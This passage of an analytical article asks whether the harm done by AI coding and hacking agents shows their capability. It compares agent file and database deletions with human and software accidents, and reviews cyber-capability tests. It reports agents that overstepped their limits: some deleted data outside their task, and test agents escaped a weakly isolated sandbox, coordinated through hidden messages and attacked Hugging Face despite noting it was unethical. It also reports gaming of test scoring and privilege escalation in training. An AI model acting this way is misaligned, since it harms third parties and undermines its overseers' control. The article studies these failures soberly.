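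In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI did not want the system to behave like this even when users had turned off the safeguards. He promised new instructions for the model, more guidance towards safer permission settings, and extra protection in the harness. OpenAI later went beyond these measures by adding safety training that discourages destructive behaviour, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. It also now instructs Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME` for temporary folders, and checks dangerous deletion commands more strictly.

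We should be careful about inferring the causes of these incidents from the repairs, because each company repaired what it controlled. Railway can change its API but not Claude, and Replit can separate its customers' databases more easily than it can make a model obey a freeze. OpenAI can change both the model and the harness, and did. It would have had no reason to retrain the model if permissions had been the whole problem. Amazon controls Kiro, but the one safeguard it named in its statement was peer review.

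### The same mistakes by other models

Earlier and later accidents give some evidence about whether another model could have done the same. In December 2025, a user of Claude Code lost most of the files on a Mac. The command, quoted in Willison (2025), was meant to delete three project folders but ended with `~/`, which stands for the user's home folder. In March 2026, a user running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with full access reported in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) that files had vanished from the desktop and several other folders outside the project. In August, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to AInauten's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

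Lemos's accident also has a close parallel. Less than three weeks later, on 30 July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

Models from two competing companies made nearly the same mistakes while both companies' models were improving a great deal. The size of the loss depended on what the owners had stored, not on that improvement. This counts against the idea that greater damage shows greater capability. It doesn't show that the models make such mistakes equally often, because we know only that each model has made them.

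One developer blamed a weaker model. Sebastien Guillemot was working with Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic's safety system judged the work risky and switched the session to the older Opus 4.8. Daily News' *Claude Downgrade Bug Deletes Developer's 700GB Home Directory* reports that Opus 4.8 then wrote a cleanup script that used one variable name for two different things. The script deleted 700 gigabytes from the home folder and left untouched the temporary folder it was meant to clear. Reusing the name was a programming error, and a better programmer would make fewer of them. It is quite plausible that Fable 5 would have avoided this one, but showing that would require giving both models the same task many times.

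The accidents continued through the autumn, with the loss of the 48,000 files in September and the Swedish television season in October. In November, a user called lasertiger asked the newer GPT-6 Sol to reboot a server. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger says the agent wrecked the program that starts and manages everything else on the machine, at a cost of more than $10,000. These losses are hard to rank because a file count doesn't show what the files were worth, and the harm from losing a television season depends largely on whether anyone kept another copy.

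### What case reports leave out

The most serious gap in these reports is the number of tasks on which nothing went wrong. Sottiaux said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful" of reports and that such deletions happened "extremely rarely", but gave no total. Five deletions in 10,000 sessions would be one in every 2,000, which would worry most users, while five in 10 million would be one in every 2 million. Users don't know which rate is closer to the truth, though OpenAI presumably has a rough idea.

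Lemos's remark that no other model had ever done this to him has the same weakness. If the other models he had used each deleted a database once in 1,000 tasks, he would still have had about a 61% chance of seeing no deletions in 500 tasks. His experience could mean that GPT-5.6 is much worse than its predecessors, or that he was unlucky.

The known cases are not a fair sample either. Shumer's post drew 4.5 million views, according to an article listed in the AI Incident Database. People don't usually post about an agent that deleted a folder they could restore in a minute, and companies rarely have reason to publicise their own accidents. Amazon's outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper.

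Public incident collections have this problem too, along with some of their own. The AI Incident Database's editors build its entries from news articles and other published reports. When a new case has the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one, they file it as a "variant" under that entry. This is a sensible way to catalogue kinds of failure, but a mistake that happens a thousand times may appear as a single incident. The entries for Shumer and Lemos both list the same four articles as their reports.

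The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor but counts incidents differently. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for Shumer and Lemos, whereas the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines reports from several developers into one entry. Monthly counts of deletions would therefore differ between the two collections, and neither count would measure how often agents delete things.

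Some entries also overstate the damage. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) attributes "permanent data loss" to the Replit agent, although Lemkin recovered his data. The page labels its summary as AI-generated. Crane's post can mislead in a similar way because he wrote it before Railway had recovered anything. People who read only the post would conclude that PocketOS had permanently lost three months of bookings.

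The agent's explanation of why it acted is the weakest evidence in these reports, though it is often the most quotable. Crane calls the PocketOS agent's reply a confession and describes it as "the agent on the record, in writing". But the agent wrote it after Crane had asked why it deleted the data. A language model answers that question as it answers any other, by producing text that fits the conversation, and an apology fits this one very well. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of such details.

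The confession contains at least one doubtful claim. The agent says that it "violated every principle I was given", but the rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The rule's purpose arguably covers the deletion, as the agent itself argues, but a reader who sees only the headline would think that it had broken a direct order. Replit's agent, which had been wrong about the rollback, judged its own actions just as harshly. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked the agent to rate the catastrophe, it gave a score of 95 out of 100.

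People rely on these explanations to classify the accident. The PocketOS agent made an error of judgement if it really guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but it was reckless if it knew the deletion might reach production and went ahead. Railway could confirm from its own systems that the request arrived and which token came with it, but neither fact shows whether the agent guessed badly or was reckless. A record of the session made before the deletion would be better evidence, particularly if it showed what the agent had read about the volume. Claude's explanation in the December 2025 case was more useful because it relied on the user's log. Claude pointed to the stray tilde in the command, which anyone could check, and made no claim about what the agent had been thinking.

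## The same kind of damage done by people and by simple programs

People deleted production databases long before agents could, and very simple programs have cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. The company responsible or a regulator published a detailed account of what went wrong in each of four well-known accidents. No language model caused any of them, so they give some idea of how much damage is possible without one.

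### Two slips at the keyboard

GitLab runs a website where programmers store code and track their work. In January 2017, its live database was on one server, and a second server held a copy that could take over if the first failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how heavy load that evening stopped the copying between them. To restart it, an engineer had to empty the data folder on the second server by hand, but the copying tool then hung without explanation. At about 23:30 UTC, an engineer who suspected leftover files were the cause went to empty the folder again, but ran the command on the first server by mistake. The engineer stopped it a second or two after noticing, but about 300 gigabytes had already been deleted.

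GitLab's daily backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database, and a mail server had rejected the emails warning staff of the failures. Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers, because everyone assumed the other backups were enough. GitLab recovered most of its data only because an engineer happened to have copied the live database into staging about six hours before the data was lost, for an unrelated experiment. Without that copy, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of changes instead of six. The copy was on cheap, slow disks, so moving it back took around 18 hours. GitLab estimates that it lost changes to about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

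Four weeks later, an employee of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was investigating why the billing system for its storage service, S3, was slow. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the employee was authorised to do the work and was following an established procedure, which included a command to take a small number of servers out of service. The employee entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended, including some that ran the index S3 needs to find anything stored in that region.

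The index and a second system needed a full restart. AWS had not done one in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown so much since then that the restart took longer than expected. The disruption lasted from 9:37 a.m. to 1:54 p.m. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update its public status page because the page depended on S3. In *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, King (2017) listed Slack and Trello among the services affected and remarked that a typo had done what people expect of malware or a state-sponsored attack.

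AWS concluded that its tool had let an employee remove too much capacity too quickly, so it slowed the tool down and stopped it from taking any system below the minimum capacity it needs to run. The same typo should now do little harm. GitLab changed its command prompts to make clear which server an engineer was using, but put most of its effort into recovery. It reasoned that a safer version of `rm` would protect only against that one command and wouldn't help if a disk failed.

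### Old code and a faulty file

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician installing new software on eight servers had missed one. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched this function on.

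The old function broke a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It was supposed to stop when the customer had all the shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and never retested the rest. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the function kept trading. It produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 orders.

Knight had several chances to keep the loss small. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began making the same mistake. The SEC said that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable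 error into an extreme event". The loss brought Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers' Windows machines a file of new patterns for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file used 21 fields, but the program that read it supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. Earlier files had the same mismatch, but they accepted any value in the last field, so the program never read that field.

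CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was broad because many of those devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. People had to repair some of them by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online.

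Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss to the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has some interest in high estimates, but its breakdown by industry is still useful. The average loss was $6 million for a manufacturer and $143 million for an airline. The same faulty file cost an airline about 24 times as much as a manufacturer, and the difference can only have come from the companies.

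CrowdStrike released changes to its program in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first. It didn't do this for pattern files, because it regarded them as settings rather than code. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, told Congress that the file had gone to all customers in one session, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too.

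### Why the amount of harm can't rank its causes

The psychologist James Reason divided the causes of accidents into active failures, which are mistakes by the people doing the work, and latent failures, which are weaknesses already in the system. *It is time to talk about people*, an article about safety in healthcare, quotes his view that errors "are to be expected, even in the best organizations". In all four accidents, the active failure was an ordinary mistake, and latent failures let it cause so much damage.

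Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier accident. In October 2011, staff ran a weekend test with made-up data, and one of the trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. The SEC found that Knight then guarded against a repeat of that mistake without considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Leaving test data in a live system is about as careless as missing one server out of eight, but missing the server cost about 60 times as much.

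The amount of damage is a poor measure of the intelligence of whatever caused it. A ranking by damage would put CrowdStrike's file first, far above every agent in the case reports, and Knight's old function, which sent orders without checking whether to stop, second. The user whose server GPT-6 Sol wrecked in November 2026 put the cost at more than $10,000. CrowdStrike's file cost roughly half a million times as much, and it is a list of patterns that can't do anything until another program reads it.

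People infer how sophisticated a cause is from the size of the accident, even when no agent is involved. At the House hearing, the committee's chairman, Mark Green, said one would expect such a catastrophe to be "carefully executed by malicious and sophisticated nation-state actors", but, as he went on to say, it was a mistake. Green also asked whether AI had decided to launch the update. Meyers said it had not, and that the company sent out ten to twelve such updates every day. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to detect attacks, but the part that crashed was an ordinary pattern-matcher.

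GitLab and AWS are weaker evidence than Knight and CrowdStrike, because the people who made the mistakes were skilled. Neither company would have let a novice work on its live systems, so someone could argue that skill contributed to the damage by earning these people access. This is the mountaineering argument applied to people, and it doesn't work for Knight's old function. Knight hadn't trusted the function with the market because it was capable, and didn't realise that it was still on the server.

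### What the four accidents leave open

These accidents show that a cause can do enormous damage without being capable, but not that capability never adds to the damage. Similarly, some people who have never smoked get lung cancer, but those cases don't show that smoking is harmless. Finding out whether it is requires comparing how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease.

The subcommittee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, made the opposing point at the same hearing. If a routine update could do this much, he said, "just imagine what a skilled, determined nation-state actor could do". An attacker with CrowdStrike's access could have erased the machines instead of crashing them, and could have chosen the worst day to do it. But Garbarino was talking about deliberate harm, and it is less clear how skill would make an accident worse.

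Capability can increase the damage by extending what an agent can reach. Knight's function could trade only through the connections Knight had given it, and CrowdStrike's file could crash only the machines that received it. When the PocketOS agent's own login failed, it found a token, whereas a fixed program would have printed an error and stopped. Finding the token took little skill, but Knight's function could not have done it, so some capability was probably necessary for that accident.

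### A fair baseline for an agent

Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepted Amazon's argument that a person could have caused the Cost Explorer outage, but replied, "The thing is, though, that they didn't." That reply describes what happened in one outage, so it doesn't contradict Amazon's argument about what was possible. To tell whether Kiro made the outage more likely, we would need to know how often people and other tools do the same thing with the same access.

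Researchers studying whether AI systems scheme (roughly, pursue hidden goals by deception) have run into a similar problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares that research with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language, and urges researchers to rely less on anecdotes and include proper control conditions. In a study of accidental damage, the control would be the same job done by something other than the agent.

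The simplest control is a fixed script, which carries out the same steps every time. Comparing an agent with a script shows how much of the danger comes from the task and the permissions. A script written to run Bruno Lemos's tests and clean up afterwards would also have emptied his live database. At PocketOS, a script would have deleted nothing, so the agent's own choices mattered more there.

However, a script is too easy a standard for most work. People use agents for jobs whose steps nobody can write down in advance, and a script that stops at the first unexpected result is safe partly because it doesn't get the job done. A better comparison for those jobs is a human contractor with the same instructions, credentials, documents and time. A long-serving employee would be a less fair comparison, because they may know from experience that a storage volume is shared even if nobody wrote it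 down, while the agent has only what it can read.

The contractor would also have to work under the same checks. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a study of 199 incidents involving agents, classifies 25 of them as "wrong target", which covers actions on the wrong system, path, recipient or amount. GitLab's engineer made this kind of error. Another 27 are classified as "unchecked authority", where an agent took a drastic action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would have required. Suppose a company requires a colleague's approval for its engineers' changes but not for its agent's. If the agent then causes more outages than the engineers, the missing approval may fully explain the difference.

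Researchers who compare models with people often say too little about the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, or to explain why there was no human comparison. The same details matter in a test of accidental damage, because an agent that did better than ten students with no database experience might still do worse than a competent administrator.

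Comparisons of accident rates also depend on whether accidents are counted per task or per day. Suppose a contractor and an agent each destroy something important once in 10,000 tasks. The contractor finishes five tasks a day and has an accident about once in eight working years. The agent finishes 200 a day and has one every 50 days, so it causes 40 times as many accidents in the same period. An owner deciding whether to buy insurance needs the daily rate, but someone asking whether the agent is more reckless or less competent than a person needs the rate per task, because the difference in the daily rate comes entirely from the amount of work.

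Such rates are hard to measure when accidents are rare. If someone completes n tasks without an accident, the usual rule of thumb is that their accident rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that a contractor has an accident less than once in 10,000 tasks would therefore take about 30,000 accident-free tasks, or 24 years of work at five tasks a day. A practical test would have to put a hazard in every task, such as a live database named like a test copy, and count how often people and agents each make the mistake.

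## Harm that takes skill: security tests and one real break-in

We can't learn much from accidents about how good an agent is at causing harm, so security researchers test that skill by telling a model to attack something. These tests are the best evidence that some kinds of harm depend on capability. In July 2026, one such test ended with OpenAI's agents breaking into another company, so we can also look for signs that harm depends on capability in a real break-in.

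### Telling a model to attack

Most of these tests are versions of a hacking game called capture the flag. Researchers set up a computer or a small imitation network with a security weakness and isolate it from real systems. They hide a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. The model gets a shell and a goal, and it passes if it returns the right string. Because the flag is worthless, the score can depend only on how hard it was to reach.

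A model can fail such a test because it can't do the task or because it refuses to. AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks published in 2024, recorded separately how often a model refused and how well it did when it went ahead. It found that simple prompts could get models past their refusals, and that the models stayed competent afterwards.

Refusals can still distort results. In a test of biological knowledge in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, GPT-5.2 Thinking seemed to do worse than similar models, but it refused or partly withheld its answers 30% of the time. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts refusals as successes. This is cautious because the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong.

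### OpenAI's three tests

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of weaknesses that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm in these ways and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It uses one test for each skill.

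| Test | The model's task | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Solve separate puzzles of professional difficulty | No clear change | No clear change | Planning and running a whole campaign |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit weaknesses in web applications | 90% | 87% | Weaknesses in other kinds of software |
| Cyber Range | Attack a simulated network in many steps | 80% | 53% | Active defenders and the clutter of a real network |

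OpenAI calls high scores on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, because of the gaps listed in the last column. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three thresholds. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the standard for High but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

The difference on CVE-Bench is small. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so three percentage points is about three of the 102 attempts. Even so, the difference may have affected the rating, because OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High on consistency, the skill CVE-Bench measures.

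The Cyber Range result is more striking, but its pass mark is lenient. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 10% chance on each attempt would pass about 81% of the time. That standard is reasonable if the worry is an attacker who can keep trying, but it is much looser than the usual meaning of capability, which requires a model to succeed most of the time.

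Irregular, an outside security company, got less consistent results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of Irregular's simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the older GPT-5.2 Thinking solved all of them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lowest of the three at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of long, branching attacks. Irregular used a different harness for at least one of the older models, which could explain part of the difference. The ranking of models can therefore depend on the set-up, even in controlled tests.

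How well a model does harm when told to also doesn't show how often it will do harm without being told. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another model's training. Its average score, counting the best of ten attempts, was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But its rate of covert deception was low and similar to the older model's.

In two of the Cyber Range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets that a logging service had exposed by mistake and used them to avoid the intended problem. After OpenAI closed the gaps, the model solved one scenario properly and failed the other.

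### Scoring by steps and by money

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test that divides the work of building a working attack from a software flaw into 16 steps, grouped into five tiers. A program checks each step. The test uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser.

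Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview reached the top tier, where an attacker can run any code inside the engine, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that tier in the same harness. The test design is close to what Voudouris and colleagues recommend, because the researchers defined difficulty independently of the results and gave every model the same task. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

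ExploitGym is a larger test, with 898 flaws and a simpler pass mark. In the May 2026 results, each model had two hours per task, with some of the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54, according to the ExploitGym paper's figures, quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Its successor, Opus 4.7, did worse, partly because it often decided that a flaw couldn't be exploited and stopped early. Some of the tasks are impossible, so giving up was sometimes good judgement.

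Models have probably improved a great deal since then. By August, according to OpenAI, models had produced correct answers to 700 of the 898 tasks in the attempts it had examined. That total pools many attempts, some much longer than two hours, so it can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 157.

A third test, SCONE-bench, scores models by the damage they do. Each model attacks smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, and its score is the amount of simulated money it steals. On 12 recent cases, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. Here more damage does suggest more skill, because Anthropic told every model to steal and gave them all the same contracts.

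Even so, the amount stolen is a poor measure of skill. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. If the contract that only Mythos Preview exploited had held $100, the gap would have been much smaller, though Mythos Preview would have been just as skilled. They also report that the amount stolen by successive Anthropic models has been doubling about every three weeks. But a model that learns to exploit one more contract gets whatever that contract holds, so this doesn't show that the models' skill is doubling at the same rate.

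### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, each of which was supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

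The fullest independent account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave one another messages through a shared software service. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

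The agents used login details that people had left exposed on the internet and flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server to having administrator access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI identified them as its own a week later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

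Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag without doing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. At first the motive had seemed to be stealing the answers to the test. Willison described it that way in July, and OpenAI's report still says that the agents were looking for solutions.

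OpenAI had not turned on that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks before they attacked Hugging Face. They carried out this difficult attack because they misunderstood the test.

Many of them also had tasks that nobody could have solved. The 198 tasks that no model solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI wasn't checking how its models got their flags, and the models may have solved some of those tasks in unintended ways.

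OpenAI told the models to hack but not "to leave the building", as KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, explained. The agents still tried to get into Hugging Face, and they looked for other routes when one failed. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. Because the agents were trying to break in, this harm, unlike a mistaken deletion, can be evidence of what they are able to do.

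### How much skill the break-in took

An attacker has to find unreported flaws and combine them over many steps to get as far as these agents did, so a less reliable agent would usually fail. Willison makes this argument, writing that earlier generations of models might have failed at combining several methods of attack. The inference rests on the difficulty of the work, so it would be just as strong if Hugging Face had lost nothing.

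GPT-5.6 Sol worked in the same environment as the research model, which allows a partial comparison. One of its agents repeated a method of running commands on a Hugging Face server, but the company's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Agents using the research model carried out the main chain of attacks. OpenAI describes the two models as similar in scale, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But far more of the agents used the research model, and OpenAI had trained it specifically to persist and collaborate, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to skill at hacking.

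The number of agents also makes the success weaker evidence of any one agent's ability. If each agent has a 1% chance of completing a step and 700 try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, and it can then tell the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that the others could learn from the result. The break-in therefore shows what a large group of agents could do with a lot of computing time, rather than the ability of one agent.

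Wijk and colleagues also say that they would need further experiments to find out how hard the individual steps were. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were.

A later episode shows that similar access can take much less skill to obtain. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's shared software service by reusing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Judging the later agents only by their access would credit them with work the earlier agents had done.

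The size of the loss is an even worse guide to capability. It depended on what Hugging Face kept on the systems the agents reached, and on how long the agents kept going. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect something outside the agents shut them down. If the agents had continued for another day, they might have taken much more without being any more capable.

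The deletion of Matt Shumer's files in the same week took almost no skill, but it may well have been a greater loss to him than the break-in was to many Hugging Face users. The number of actions doesn't show how capable a model is either. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which gives a slightly higher count than Axios, has a section headed "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". The count mostly reflects how many agents were running and for how long.

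### Reduced refusals and weak isolation

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. This was sensible, since refusals would hide capability, but it also made the agents more likely to attempt an attack outside the test. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they did not investigate this.

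After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and harness that OpenAI gives its customers. If that holds up, the same model could do about a hundredth of the harm with the same hacking skill. OpenAI had an obvious reason to reassure its customers, but the result is also evidence against inferring a model's capability simply from the harm it does.

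Training seems to have contributed too. OpenAI found that models had sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways it hadn't intended. In one case, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site had no way to do it. The agent gave itself extra privileges on the machine and changed the time anyway. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Persistence helps a model solve hard problems and so raises its score on a security test, but it may also make the model more likely to leave the test environment.

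The isolation was weak, and OpenAI had several warnings. Agents had been leaving one another notes through the shared service since May, and some had used it to reach the internet. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. OpenAI closed the gap it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out.

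Skill and access both mattered here, and their effects are hard to separate. A weaker agent might never have got out of the test, so the agents' skill increased r, the chance that something valuable was within reach. But OpenAI had connected every agent to a shared service that could reach the internet. Without such a connection, even a very skilled agent probably wouldn't have got out.

### The dispute over responsibility

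Public officials have mostly blamed OpenAI. In August, 15 states accused it of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency", according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". If the law applies, OpenAI can't use that defense, however capable the agents were. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

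California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly built and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state wants a court to declare the company a public nuisance and order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

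Bonta's case depends on both capability and access. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his office's argument that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". OpenAI had less excuse for weak isolation the more capable it believed its models to be. Amazon, by contrast, treated capability and access as alternative explanations when it defended itself over the Cost Explorer outage, blaming the access controls and not the AI.

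The state also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure would be more useful if OpenAI or the state had said how many tests there were and how serious each case was.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In its technical report, it attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. But the break-in looks less unexpected given OpenAI's own timeline, which shows that agents had already escaped onto the internet through the same service in May. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

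## Tests of accidental damage across models

Researchers test for accidental damage by giving each model an identical task in an isolated environment and counting the harm nobody asked for. Unlike case reports, these tests can show how different models do the same job with the same permissions. OpenAI has run such a test since 2025.

### Overwriting a user's work

Programmers often keep editing a project while an agent is working on it. The agent then finds changes it didn't make, and may delete them to restore the version it started from. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits.

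OpenAI tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for the results its developer wants. While GPT-5.2-Codex worked on a task, another model played the user and made conflicting edits. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5.2-Codex if it didn't undo them. It also built a test of whether models preserve a user's changes and avoid destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75 and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76. If the score is the share of tasks without damage, the failure rate fell from 34% to 24% while the models also got better at programming.

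OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5.2-Codex for leaving a user's edits alone and then tested it on the same behaviour. The rising score shows that a developer can reduce one kind of accidental damage while making its models more capable, but not that the extra capability reduced the damage or that more capable models are more careful in general.

The individual steps are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2-Codex scored only 0.01 higher than the model before it, so either the training added little or the earlier model already had something similar. OpenAI doesn't report the number of tasks, but with 200 tasks, chance alone would typically move each score by about 0.03. The rise from 0.66 to 0.76 would then probably be real, but the final 0.01 gain could easily be due to chance.

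OpenAI changed its models' instructions as well as their training. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it added text to the command-line version of Codex telling the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Five months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that the company had tested and released earlier models with extra cautious prompting, and had trained the GPT-5.6 models to do without it. Scores from before and after the change in prompting therefore don't form a single trend.

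GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote nothing in 83% of the test's tasks. But a model that scored 100% could still make the mistake that deleted Matt Shumer's files, because that accident involved no conflicting edits.

### Careful models and stuck models

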